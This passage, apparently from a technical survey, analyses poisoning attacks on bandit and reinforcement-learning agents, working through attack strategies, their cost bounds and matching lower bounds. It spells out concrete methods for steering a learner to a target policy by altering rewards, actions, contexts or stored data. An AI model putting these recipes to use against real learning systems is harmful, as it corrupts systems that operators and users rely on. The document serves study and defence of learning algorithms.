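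The attackable and robust representations come from the same three tasks. Training the features involves chance, and the researchers repeated it, stopping some runs early, until they had enough representations of each kind. The results therefore show whether a particular set of learned features is attackable, not whether the Half-Cheetah task itself is, and another training run on the same task may give the opposite result. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, but they conclude that their program accurately predicts attack success there. The experiments support this conclusion only for a learner that uses the same features the program analysed.

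The cost test can wrongly indicate sublinear growth. It fits a straight line to the first 500 points of the cumulative cost, extends the line to the end of training and checks whether the later costs lie mostly below it. Suppose an attacker changes rewards by a total of 1 per episode for 500 episodes and by 0.5 per episode after that. After 20,000 episodes the cost is 10,250, far below the 20,000 on the line, so the test reports sublinear growth, even though the cost will keep growing linearly by 0.5 per episode. If the cost grows at a constant rate throughout, it stays on the line, so small fluctuations decide the result.

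In robust environments, the researchers look for a total attack cost that grows linearly or faster, and they expect it to grow faster than linearly. Faster-than-linear growth can't continue indefinitely if each change has a maximum size, because the total can then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. A curve over 20,000 episodes can show whether an attacker is intervening less than before, but it can't establish the long-run growth rate.

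In a separate set of 20 trials per class, the researchers also measured the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy. It fell towards zero in attackable cases and stayed large in robust ones. However, they calculated this distance from the weights of the two neural networks, and networks with very different weights can behave the same way, so the behaviour test is more direct evidence.

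In a further experiment, the researchers tested how errors in the inputs affect the program's verdict. They generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps, and added random noise to the reward weights. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | Optimum above 0.1 | Optimum between −0.1 and 0.1 | Optimum below −0.1 |
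|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

Clear verdicts hold up under considerable noise in the rewards, but verdicts based on values near zero become little better than chance. The two-state environment, at −0.1, is at the edge of this uncertain range. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no verdicts, but even small amounts of noise in the features changed many. Feature noise is the most relevant kind of error for the control tasks, because their features come from an imperfect training process.

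## What the attacker pays for not knowing the environment

The oracle attack requires the arms' true means. In practice, an attacker would have to estimate them during training from the rewards it intercepts. It only sees rewards for the arms the learner chooses, and a successful attack makes the learner choose the target almost every time, so the attacker gets plenty of data about the target and very little about the other arms. Not knowing the true means therefore adds little to the attack's cost if the attack only requires knowledge of the target, but it can add a great deal otherwise.

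### Estimating the cut in a bandit

Jun and colleagues' attacks require only an estimate of the target's mean. After n tries, they bound the error in an arm's average by

β(n) = √[(2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/(3δ))]

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and K is the number of arms. With probability above 1 − δ, this bound holds for all arms in all rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 is large enough. With two arms and δ = 0.05, β is then 0.27 after 100 tries, 0.034 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million.

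Suppose the learner is epsilon-greedy and the target is B. Each time the learner picks A, the attacker cuts the reward just enough to bring A's recorded average down to B's average minus 2β(n), where n is the number of times the learner has picked B. Even if B's average is too high by β now and too low by β later, it stays above A's, so the learner picks B whenever it isn't exploring. The attacker doesn't have to estimate A's mean, because it has seen or set every reward in the learner's record for A.

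If the exploration rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, Jun and colleagues bound the cost by a quantity of order

(sum of the gaps) · log T + σK · √(log T)

up to factors of log log T. The oracle attack already costs an amount of order log T, so estimation adds only the term in √(log T), which matters less and less as training goes on. In a simulation with a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the learner chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Random exploration and the initial try of each arm explain about five of the six remaining choices, so the attacker could hardly have done better.

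Jun and colleagues attack a version of UCB whose bonus is 3σ√(log t / n). Against this learner, the attacker lowers A's average by a further margin g. The learner can return to A only while A's bonus is at least g, so it tries A at most 2 + 9σ² log T / g² times. The next table applies their theorem on attack cost to the two-arm example with g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, separating the amount due to a 0.3 cut at every try from the allowance for errors in the estimates.

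| T | Cuts of 0.3 | Allowance for estimation | Limit on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 622 | 578 | 1,201 |
| 10⁶ | 933 | 722 | 1,655 |
| 10⁸ | 1,244 | 845 | 2,089 |

Estimation nearly doubles the limit in a short run and raises it by about two thirds in a long one. In Jun and colleagues' ten-million-round simulation, the learner chose the target only 156 times without an attack and left it only twice under attack. The attacker's early uncertainty contributes to this result, because β is large when the learner has tried the target only a few times, so the first cut is large and keeps the learner away from A for a very long time.

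If the attacker knows T in advance, they can use this effect by choosing a margin proportional to σ√(log T). The cost then grows only like √(log T). An attacker who knows the means can achieve the same rate in the same way. In the two-arm example, a margin of about 5.6 would limit the cost over a million rounds to about 30.

These attacks need rewards without a lower limit. After one try of B, β is 1.56, so the attacker has to push A's average more than 3 below B's. If rewards can't be negative, the attacker can't do this until the learner has tried B about 115 times, even without the extra margin. Jun and colleagues leave bounded rewards to later work.

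### An attack that ignores the learner's algorithm

Jun and colleagues design one attack for epsilon-greedy and another for UCB. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* describes an adaptive attack, called ACE, for an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. Whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker cuts the reward by

estimated lead over the target + β(tries of the arm) + β(tries of the target)

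or by nothing if this sum is negative. The estimates use the genuine rewards. As long as the error bounds hold, the cut exceeds the arm's true lead, so the attacker avoids the main danger of the constant attack. The theorem gives a cost of order log T against any learner with logarithmic regret.

However, the proof uses the same argument as for the constant attack, where the target leads by a fixed margin. Under ACE, the margin comes from the β terms and shrinks towards zero as the estimates improve. The constant in a logarithmic regret bound grows without limit as the margin shrinks, so the conclusion doesn't follow for every learner.

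With UCB, A's recorded average after n tries is about 2β(n) below B's, and both this gap and A's bonus shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A rough calculation with the bonus above suggests that the number of times UCB tries A could grow like T^(9/16), which is sublinear but much faster than log T. The attacker could restore a fixed margin by adding a small constant to every cut.

In simulations of 100,000 rounds, ACE had a slightly higher attack cost than Jun and colleagues' attack against epsilon-greedy and a much higher one against UCB. One would expect the large gap against UCB if the margin shrinks as fast as the bonus.

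### Learners that use information about the user

Before each choice, a contextual bandit receives information called the context, such as the features of a website's current visitor. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where each arm has its own weights and its expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features. Because the arms don't share weights, an attacker can lower one arm's rewards without affecting the others, unlike in the linear bandits of the previous section.

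Garcelon and colleagues point out a different problem with ACE: its cuts change as the attacker's estimates improve, so the learner no longer faces a fixed environment, and a regret bound proved for fixed environments may not hold. If all expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can avoid this problem by replacing every reward from a non-target arm with random noise that averages 0. The learner then faces a fixed environment in which the target is best in every context, as long as the target's expected reward stays above some positive constant. This attack works against any no-regret learner and doesn't require the attacker to estimate the arms' rewards.

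The drawback of this simplicity is that each intervention removes the arm's whole expected reward, even when the arm is only slightly better than the target. Against LinUCB, the detailed bound on the number of non-target choices grows with the square of log T, although the paper's abstract describes the cost as logarithmic.

Garcelon and colleagues also adapted ACE to contexts and tested both attacks over a million rounds on four learners:

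- On artificial data, each learner chose the target in more than 99.4% of rounds on average under the adapted ACE attack, and in more than 97.8% under the noise attack.
- On two real datasets, with ratings of jokes and films, the average was above 94% for all attacks. In the worst case, which involved the noise attack, it was above 77%.

The shifting environment therefore didn't protect these learners in practice, even though there is no general guarantee for the adapted ACE attack.

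In the same paper, another attacker changes the context instead of the reward. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies all the features by a large constant. LinUCB receives an ordinary reward for what looks like an extreme context, so it estimates that the arm's weights are small. The attacker needs a lower bound on the target arm's reward to choose the constant, and needs to know LinUCB's internal state to predict which arm it will choose.

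When 30% of the arms were acceptable targets, this attack raised LinUCB's share of target choices on artificial data from 29% to 99%. It raised the share only from 27% to 31% for a learner based on Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess of each arm's reward and picks the arm with the highest guess. The attack may have had little effect there because the attacker can't predict random draws. But on the joke ratings, the same learner's share rose from 26% to 97%, so randomness is not a dependable defence.

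### Finding the worst action

Action poisoning requires more than knowledge of the target. The α-portion attack relies on the worst action in each state, which an attacker can't identify without knowing the environment. Liu and Lai (2021) therefore propose LCB-H, an attack that looks during training for the worst action in each state and at each step.

When the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker submits the action they suspect is worst with probability 1/H, and the target action otherwise. They pick the suspected worst action by subtracting an error allowance from each non-target action's estimated Q-value and taking the lowest result. An action can have the lowest result because its estimate is low or because the attacker has rarely submitted it, which makes its allowance large. UCB does the reverse, adding a bonus to each estimate and taking the highest result.

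The probability 1/H is a compromise between attacking and learning. To estimate an action's Q-value, the attacker needs to see what happens if the target policy follows it. Episodes in which the attacker submits a suspected worst action at a later step don't show this, so their later rewards get a weight of zero. Each time the attacker submits the target action in place of a deviation, the weight increases by a factor of H/(H − 1), which corrects for the discarded cases. If the attacker used the suspected worst action with probability α, the weight could reach

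1/(1 − α)^(H−1)

With ten steps, the weight can reach 2.6 for α = 1/10 but 512 for α = 1/2, and a few episodes with weights that large could dominate the estimate. At α = 1, every episode with a later deviation would drop out. With α = 1/H, the weight never exceeds e, about 2.72, however long the episode is.

The error allowance after n submissions of an action at step h is

(e(H − h) + 1) · √[2 log(2SAT/p)/n]

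where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T counts steps and p sets the probability of error. In Liu and Lai's main simulation, the allowance at the first step is about 204/√n for p = 0.01. It takes about 1.9 million submissions of one action in one state to bring it down to 0.15, the spacing between the simulation's reward levels.

Liu and Lai's bound on the cost and the loss adds two terms. The exploration term, given earlier, covers the search for the worst action. The regret term is

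H · [R(T) + 2H²√(R(T) log(1/p))] / Δ

For an attacker who knows the environment, the expected cost is at most R(T)/Δ, with the same gap Δ. Not knowing the environment multiplies this limit by H, because the attacker then uses the worst action for only one deviation in H, so an average deviation looks worse than the target by only Δ/H.

In the simulated environment, with Δ at its most favourable value of 0.6 and regret of √T, the regret term is about 3.9 million changed actions, compared with the 13.7 billion calculated earlier for the exploration term. The regret term grows faster, but it doesn't overtake the exploration term until training reaches about 10¹⁸ steps. By these bounds, nearly all the changed actions in a realistic attack result from the attacker not knowing which action is worst.

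The simulations are much more favourable to the attacker. Over a billion episodes, LCB-H cost only slightly more than an attack with full knowledge against each of three learners. The result was the same in a second environment, a small maze in which the attacker wanted the learner to avoid a rewarding shortcut. But the attacker with full knowledge also used the worst action only with probability 1/H, though it didn't need to. If it had used that action with probability 1, the upper limit on its cost would have been ten times lower. The comparison therefore shows that searching for the worst action added little to the cost, but it leaves out the cost of using that action only some of the time in order to learn.

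### When the attack makes the environment shift

Garcelon and colleagues' objection to ACE also applies to LCB-H. The attacker may submit one action in early episodes and another later, so the same choice by the learner leads to different rewards and states at different times.

In the two-arm example, suppose the attacker only watches during the learner's first 1,000 picks of A, then starts cutting A's reward from 0.7 to 0.4. A's recorded average doesn't fall to B's 0.5 until the learner has picked A another 2,000 times. A regret bound for arms with fixed means of 0.4 and 0.5 doesn't account for these extra picks, because A's high early rewards would be extremely unlikely in that environment. Jun and colleagues' attacks avoid the delay by correcting the whole average at once, which requires a very large cut.

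This is why Liu and Lai assume that the learner has low dynamic regret, which is the sum over episodes of

value of the best policy for that episode − value of the policy the learner followed

with both values computed in the environment as the attacker has altered it for that episode. If the learner's dynamic regret is at most R(T), the argument from low regret works again, because the learner has to keep up with the changes.

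No learner can satisfy this assumption in every changing environment. Suppose a coin toss decides in each round which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Any learner earns 0.5 per round on average, while the best arm in each round always earns 1, so the expected dynamic regret over T rounds is T/2. A useful bound therefore requires a limit on how much the environment changes. Liu and Lai assume the bound rather than deriving it from how quickly their attack settles on a fixed action. The assumption also excludes standard learners such as UCB1, whose guarantees cover only fixed environments, although the low-cost argument was most convincing for these learners.

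Liu and Lai's theorem assumes more than its proof requires. The proof compares the learner with the target policy, which stays the same in every episode, and uses the changing best policy only to obtain an upper bound. It would also work for any learner guaranteed low regret against every fixed policy, provided that the guarantee still holds when the environment changes in response to the learner's past behaviour. Some bandit algorithms designed for adversarial rewards have such guarantees.

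One can also avoid the assumption by analysing a particular learner. Liu and Lai do this for UCB-H, a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. They prove that LCB-H steers it at a cost of order log T, without any assumption about dynamic regret. The main term of this bound is

H¹⁰ · S · A · log(2SAT/p) / Δ²

up to a constant, compared with H⁴ in the exploration term of the general theorem. For the simulated environment, even without the constant, it comes to about 4,500 times the number of steps in the whole run. The result establishes the long-run growth rate for a standard learner, but it gives no useful limit for a run of any realistic length.

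If rewards have a known lowest value, the attacker may not have to adapt. Two examples are the noise attack by Garcelon and colleagues and the combined attack by Rangi and colleagues, which substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. Both attacks keep the altered environment fixed, so ordinary regret bounds apply and not knowing the environment doesn't increase the growth rate.

### Comparing the price across longer tasks

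In tasks with several steps, making up for what a wrong action leads to later seems to require knowledge of the transition probabilities. In their 2022 paper, Rangi and colleagues avoid estimating them by assuming the worst. Their attack on learners with unbounded rewards keeps upper and lower confidence bounds only for the average reward of each state and action. When the learner deviates at step h, the attacker reports

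L(target action) − ε + (H − h) · (lowest L − highest U)

where L and U are the lower and upper bounds, and the lowest and highest values are taken over all states and actions. The last term covers the case in which the wrong action leads to the highest possible rewards and the target action to the lowest.

In Rangi and colleagues' two-state environment, with ε = 0.1, an attacker who doesn't know the transitions would report a reward of −0.6 for switching at the first step, even with perfect estimates. An attacker who knew them could report −0.2. Not knowing them therefore means changing the reward by 1.6 instead of 1.2 when the learner takes a wrong first step. But the target action then leads by 0.5 instead of 0.1 at that step, which gives the learner a stronger reason not to repeat the mistake.

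According to the theorem, not knowing the environment increases the attack cost by a factor of order √(log T), which is 3.7 for a million episodes, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes an ordinary regret bound for the learner without an attack, even though the reported rewards drift as the confidence bounds tighten, so the objection about shifting environments is relevant here too.

An attacker who insists on learning the transitions may pay far more. A 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues considers an attacker who faces L learners and wants all of them to adopt the target policy. The attacker first explores the environment and then uses what they have learned. Rangi and colleagues calculate that this costs on the order of

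T · log L + L · √T

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is linear in T, but the attacker pays it once for all the learners together. Suppose each learner trains for a million rounds and all constants are 1. With 10 learners, the cost is 23% of the total number of rounds, and with 1,000 learners it is 0.8%. According to Rangi and colleagues, the attack doesn't work at all for a small number of learners, and attacking each learner separately with their own method would remove the linear term. The two results concern different settings, however, since Rakhsha and colleagues study tasks that never end and Rangi and colleagues study episodes.

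Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a black-box attack for linear MDPs, where the attacker knows the features but not the reward weights or the transitions. It has two stages:

1. For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker reports artificial rewards that make the target policy look best, including false rewards for the target's own actions. To design them, the attacker estimates only how each action affects the artificial value of the next state. The learner starts to follow the target, which provides data on the target's true value.
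2. For the remaining episodes, the attacker uses this data to set fixed penalties for non-target actions. The target's rewards return to normal, apart from temporary corrections that offset the false rewards of the first stage.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the cost is at most

H · T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · (√(T · T₁) + T/√T₁)

where d is the number of features, S the number of states and T counts episodes. A longer first stage gives better estimates, which lowers the last term, but it raises the other two. The best compromise is T₁ proportional to √T, which makes the cost grow like T^(3/4). With full knowledge and a learner whose regret is √T, the cost would grow like √T.

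The table compares the growth rates, leaving out constants. The known-environment column assumes the same type of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker estimates | Environment known | Environment unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts against UCB | Target's mean | log T | log T, plus a smaller term |
| Noise in place of non-target rewards | Nothing | R(T) | R(T) |
| LCB-H | Worst action in every state | R(T)/Δ | H · R(T)/Δ, plus a log T term |
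| Penalties with unbounded rewards | Average rewards | √T | √T · √(log T) |
| Many learners | Rewards and transitions | L · √T | T · log L + L · √T |
| Two-stage attack on linear MDPs | Effects on next states, target's value | √T | T^(3/4) |

The T^(3/4) bound depends on more conditions than the others. The learner must build a model of the environment and explore optimistically. The attacker needs a set of states that includes every starting state and that the learner cannot leave through any permitted action. The learner must try sufficiently varied actions in those states, and all altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The first stage must give the target a clear lead within T₁ episodes, and the second must find penalties that maintain a lead. The theorem also assumes that the learner's regret stays low after the switch between stages, which leaves part of the problem of a shifting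 environment unsolved.

If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but this result is weaker than a negative result from the margin program for a known environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that an attack with a different set of states, or a different form of attack, might still succeed.

Even when all the conditions hold, the factors in front of T^(3/4) are large. For linear MDPs the size of those in the noise tests, with 10 features, 10 steps and 20 states, their product is 200,000. Ignoring the remaining constants and logarithms, the bound falls below one full-sized reward change per step only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes. The experiments on control tasks lasted at most 20,000 episodes.

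## How low the cost can go

Most of the costs calculated so far are upper bounds. Each applies to one particular attack, so a better attack might cost less. A lower bound shows that every attack below a certain cost fails. If the two bounds grow at the same rate, no attack's cost can grow more slowly, although a better attack may still reduce the constants.

Upper and lower bounds often cover different sets of learners. The low-regret argument gives an upper bound for every no-regret learner, as long as the attacker can create a margin. Finding one learner that can't be steered at a lower cost in one environment is enough to prove that no attack achieves a lower cost against all of these learners, though the cost of steering other learners may be far lower.

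### One large cut against UCB

The attack on UCB by Jun and colleagues has a cost of order log T, or √(log T) if the attacker knows T in advance. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020; final version published 2024) describes an attack that comes close to the lower rate even if the attacker doesn't know T. Both attacks work only if the attacker can change a reward by any amount.

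The saving comes from UCB's exploration bonus. In the version that both papers study, an arm's bonus after n tries is 3σ√(log t / n). After one try of arm A, this bonus can't exceed 3σ√(log T) before the end of a run of T rounds. In the two-arm example, with σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the limit is 5.58. B's score almost never falls below B's true mean of 0.5. If the attacker reports −5.08 for A's first reward, A's score therefore can't pass B's during the run, and the learner never tries A again. A's genuine reward averages 0.7, so this single change costs 5.78 on average. In general,

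cost = gap + 3σ√(log T)

where the gap is A's true lead over B. Waiting makes the attack more expensive. Suppose the learner has tried A n times before the attacker drives it away for good. The bonus is smaller by then, but the attacker has to lower an average of n rewards, so the total change is

cost = n · gap + 3σ√(n log T)

For a million rounds, this rises from 5.78 at n = 1 to 76 at n = 100. If the attacker keeps A behind by only a small fixed margin, n is proportional to log T, and both terms of the formula grow like log T.

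The single cut assumes that the attacker knows B's mean and the length of training. An attacker who has seen only one reward from B needs an allowance for error, which raises the cost in the example to about 8.9. If the attacker doesn't know when training will end, no fixed cut is certain to keep the learner away from A, because the bonus keeps growing. Zuo's attack therefore makes larger cuts over time. After the learner's nth try of A, it lowers A's average to at least 3σeⁿ below B's, plus the allowance for error. In the example, the learner can't return to A before about round 1,600, and after a second try it can't return before about round 10⁴⁷. Two tries in a million rounds would bring the attacker's cost to about 23. In general, the number of tries grows no faster than log log T, and not knowing the length of training multiplies the cost by at most a factor of order log log T.

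Zuo simulated the attack over a million rounds on two arms with normally distributed rewards. The table gives the average total cost when the better arm's mean reward was 1 higher than the other's.

| Noise σ | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

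The learner tried the better arm at most twice in any run of the new attacks. These runs confirm that the cost is low, but they all had the same length, so they don't test how the cost grows with training time T.

### The matching lower bound

Zuo also proves that no attack on this version of UCB can beat the √(log T) rate. Suppose there are two arms with normally distributed rewards, the run is long enough, and the attacker spends less than

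gap + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1

Then, with 90% probability, the learner picks the better arm in more than one in 26 rounds. The theorem covers every attack, even if the attacker knows T or also changes the target's rewards. The proof considers the last round in which the learner picks the target. In that round, the better arm must have the lower score, so the attacker must have offset both that arm's true lead and its bonus.

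The theorem's constants are too small to be useful in practice. In the two-arm example, the bound is negative until training reaches about 10²³ rounds. The factor of 0.22 is small because it must cover every possible number of tries. Inserting the example's numbers at an earlier step of the proof gives a minimum cost of about 3.5 for a million rounds. The single cut, at 5.78, therefore costs less than twice as much as the best possible attack.

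### Rewards with a lowest value

Genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a reported reward of −5.08 would be obviously wrong. If the operator rejects values outside that range, the most the attacker can do to A is report 0 every time the learner tries it. A's score is then just its bonus, which stays above 0.5 until the learner has tried A about 9 log T times. Each try costs the attacker 0.7 on average. The table compares the resulting costs for an attacker who leaves B's rewards unchanged.

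| T | One cut, no limit on rewards | Rewards can't fall below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4.8 | 58 |
| 10⁶ | 5.8 | 87 |
| 10⁸ | 6.6 | 116 |

Rangi and colleagues (2021) prove that a roughly logarithmic cost is unavoidable against UCB when all rewards stay between 0 and 1. Their version of UCB gives each arm a bonus of √(8 log t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the arm has been tried. An arm with fewer than log(t/2) tries has a bonus above 2.8, while the score of a frequently tried arm can't be much above 1. UCB must therefore return to the less-tried arm, whatever the rewards have been. With two arms, each is guaranteed at least log(t/2) tries from about round 13,000 onwards.

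A total change much smaller than log T, spread over about log T tries, barely moves an arm's average. The theorem shows that UCB's regret stays sublinear if the total change is at most (log T)^(1−ε), for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore can't install an inferior arm within this budget, since that would cause linear regret. Rangi and colleagues describe these budgets as o(log T), which is slightly too broad because it includes budgets the theorem doesn't cover, such as log T / log log T.

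### Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy

In Zuo's version of Thompson sampling, the random guess for each arm comes from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance 1/n, where n is the number of times the arm has been tried. After one try of A, the guess has a standard deviation of 1. To keep the learner away from A for T rounds, the attacker needs to put A's average √(2 log T) below B's mean, which is 5.26 for a million rounds. The chance that the learner picks A in a given round is then less than one in ten million, so it probably won't return to A in that time. Lowering A's average this far has an attack cost of about 5.5.

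The cost again grows like √(log T), and Zuo proves a lower bound that grows at the same rate. In sufficiently long runs, an attack that costs no more than gap + 0.1√(log T) has about an 80% chance of failing, meaning that the learner picks the better arm in more than a tenth of the rounds. The noise level σ doesn't multiply √(log T) here, because this learner's random guesses have the same spread however noisy the rewards are. This explains why noise had a smaller effect on the cost for Thompson sampling than for UCB in the simulations.

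Epsilon-greedy doesn't allow this shortcut, because it keeps exploring A however bad A looks. If the exploration rate is 10/t, the learner tries A by chance about 63 times in a million rounds. Each genuine reward pulls A's recorded average back up, and the attacker has to remove at least A's lead of 0.2 per try, or about 13 in total. When the exploration rate is 2c/t, Zuo's lower bound is

c · gap · log T / 6

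The theorem applies only to runs long enough for exploration alone to reveal the gap.

An earlier version of the paper, Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), concludes that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised learners such as epsilon-greedy. The later result for Thompson sampling weakens this contrast. Thompson sampling is also randomised, but it explores an arm less when that arm looks bad, which is enough for the attack to work.

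### Learners built for changing rewards

The bounds above assume that each arm has a fixed average reward. Ma and Zhou drop this assumption and study learners such as Exp3 whose regret is of order T^α, where α is between 1/2 and 1.

In the "easy" case, the target's reward is at least some fixed amount ρ in every round. The attacker sets all other arms' rewards to 0 and leaves the target's unchanged. The low-regret argument then applies with a margin of ρ, so the cost is at most of order T^α/ρ. The rate stays the same if the target's reward is below ρ in at most about T^α rounds. Even this condition is stricter than necessary. If the target's reward is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round, it is 0 in about half of the rounds, but an off-target pick still adds 0.5 to the regret on average.

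A target that always pays 0 is harder to install, because the attacker can't make any other arm look worse. Ma and Zhou's general attack therefore also raises the target's reward to t^(−γ) whenever it is lower than that. The target gets a lead that shrinks over time, like the one used earlier to break ties in games. The choice of γ involves a trade-off:

- The learner makes at most about T^(α+γ) off-target picks, so a slowly shrinking lead (a small γ) steers it better.
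- Raising the target's rewards costs up to about T^(1−γ), so a small γ makes the attack more expensive.

The two quantities grow at the same rate when γ = (1 − α)/2, which gives a total cost of order T^((1+α)/2). If regret is of order √T, the total cost is of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the cost over a million rounds is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 in the easy case.

Ma and Zhou tested the general attack on Exp3 with a target that always paid 0 and another arm that always paid 1. With γ = 1/4, the total cost rose from 420 over a thousand rounds to 114,000 over a million, while the cost per round fell from 0.42 to 0.11. Increasing T from 100,000 to a million multiplied the total cost by about 6.2, close to the predicted 5.6. The learner picked the target in 92.4% of the million rounds. With γ = 0.1, it picked the target in 98.1% of them, but the cost was higher.

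The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which case applies. When Ma and Zhou used the general attack in their easy example, where the target's reward was always 0.5, it cost almost exactly as much as the simpler attack.

### Where the gap remains

Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that succeeds against every learner with regret of order T^α must have a cost of at least order T^α against some learner in some environment. Their proof uses Exp3 in an environment where A always gives a reward of 1 and the target always gives 0.5.

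Exp3 picks each arm with a certain probability and lowers that probability when the arm's reward is below the maximum. The learning rate, η, controls how strongly it reacts. In any round, the expected probability of picking A falls by at most η times the expected shortfall that the learner records from A. With two arms, this probability starts at 1/2 and has to approach 0, so the total shortfall must reach about 1/(2η). A's true reward is always 1, so the attacker has to create all of this shortfall. Setting η = T^(−α) keeps the learner's regret at order T^α and makes the cost at least about T^α/2.

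For a million rounds and η = 0.001, the minimum is about 500. The standard regret bound for this learner is about 1,700, which limits the easy attack's cost to about 3,400. The Exp3 simulation described earlier had a cost of 14,500 in the same environment, so it must have used a different learning rate or additional exploration.

The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in the easy case. In the general case, the best-known attack costs T^((1+α)/2), while the lower bound is still T^α, since its proof uses an easy environment. With regret of order √T, the lowest possible rate for an attack that works on all of these learners could be anywhere from √T to T^(3/4). Ma and Zhou leave the exact rate open. The gap between the exponents shrinks as α approaches 1.

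In this setting, lower bounds on the cost of causing linear regret don't always apply to attacks that steer the learner to a target. Suppose A gives a reward of 1/√T in every round and the target gives 0. A learner that always picks the target loses only √T in total, or 1,000 in a million rounds. A robust learner that guarantees regret of order √T might therefore still settle on the target.

### The square-root rate in tasks with several steps

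In their 2022 paper, Rangi and colleagues call the √T cost of their combined attack on actions and rewards order-optimal. Their argument that no attack can do better relies on a robust learner from Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. If C is the total change to rewards and transition probabilities, this learner's regret is at most of order

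√T + C²

up to logarithms. Swapping an action changes both the reward and the probabilities of the next state, so the bound covers the combined attack too. If C grows more slowly than √T by more than a logarithmic factor, the regret is sublinear. The attacker then can't have installed an inferior policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a total change of 100 over a million episodes limits the regret to 11,000, or about 1% of the number of episodes. A total change of 1,000 raises the limit above a million, so the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack.

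Rangi and colleagues attribute this guarantee to an algorithm called BARBAR-RL, but Chen and colleagues prove BARBAR-RL's guarantee only for attackers who must commit before seeing the learner's policy. Their bound for attackers who see each action applies to another algorithm in the same paper, BrutePolicyElimination-RL. The argument works with that algorithm instead.

This result shows that an attack meant to work on every order-optimal learner can't have a guaranteed cost much below √T, though some of these learners can be steered at lower cost. Rangi and colleagues call a learner order-optimal if its regret is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This includes UCB, which an attacker can steer at logarithmic cost in a bandit. UCB-H, the version of Q-learning from the previous section, is also vulnerable to action poisoning at logarithmic cost in tasks with several steps.

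The robust learner is also impractical. It estimates the value of every policy in a large set, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method for doing so is inefficient. An environment with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps has about 10⁷⁰ deterministic policies. The lower bound therefore shows what is possible in principle, but gives little reason to expect a cost of √T from the learners people use in practice.

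*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that for any learner with the best possible regret rate when not attacked, there is some environment where an attacker can force linear regret with a budget of order √T, up to logarithms. A learner that guarantees a higher attack cost in every environment must therefore have a worse regret rate when nobody attacks it.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants. The UCB and Thompson sampling rates also omit factors of log log T, and the last row omits all logarithmic factors.

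| Learner | Permitted manipulation | Upper bound | Lower bound | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | Rewards, by any amount | √(log T) | √(log T) | Fixed average rewards; lower bound for normally distributed rewards |
| UCB | Rewards, kept between 0 and 1 | log T | (log T)^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0 | Fixed average rewards; target's average above 0 |
| Thompson sampling | Rewards, by any amount | √(log T) | √(log T) | Fixed average rewards; normally distributed guesses with variance 1/n |
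| Epsilon-greedy, exploration rate proportional to 1/t | Rewards, by any amount | log T | log T | Fixed average rewards; long enough training |
| Any with regret T^α, easy case | Rewards, kept between 0 and 1 | T^α | T^α for a version of Exp3 | Target pays at least a fixed amount in every round |
| Any with regret T^α, general case | Rewards, kept between 0 and 1 | T^((1+α)/2) | T^α, from the easy case | No condition on the target's rewards |
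| Any episodic learner with regret √T | Actions and rewards, with rewards kept between 0 and 1 | √T | √T for one robust learner | Target's average reward above 0 in every state |

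## Poisoning stored data before learning begins

A learner under the drag-down attack soon stops picking A, so it never collects most of the rewards that would have shown A to be better. A stored dataset already contains those rewards, and the attacker has to outweigh all of them.

Suppose a log holds N records each for treatments A and B, with averages of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, and the learner adopts the treatment with the higher average. To lower A's average by d, the attacker has to lower the sum of its records by N·d, however they spread the changes. Putting B ahead by 0.1 this way requires d = 0.3, so the attack costs 0.3N. The table compares this cost with the earlier limit on the cost of steering an online learner whose regret is at most √T.

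| Records or rounds | Records for A in the log | Cost of altering the log | Limit on cost during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 949 |

Poisoning a hundred times as much data takes a hundred times as much total change to the rewards when the data is in storage, but only about ten times as much during learning. With stored data, the attacker also no longer gains anything by leaving the target's rewards alone. The attacker changes each record only once, so raising B's rewards by 0.3 takes the same total change as lowering A's by 0.3.

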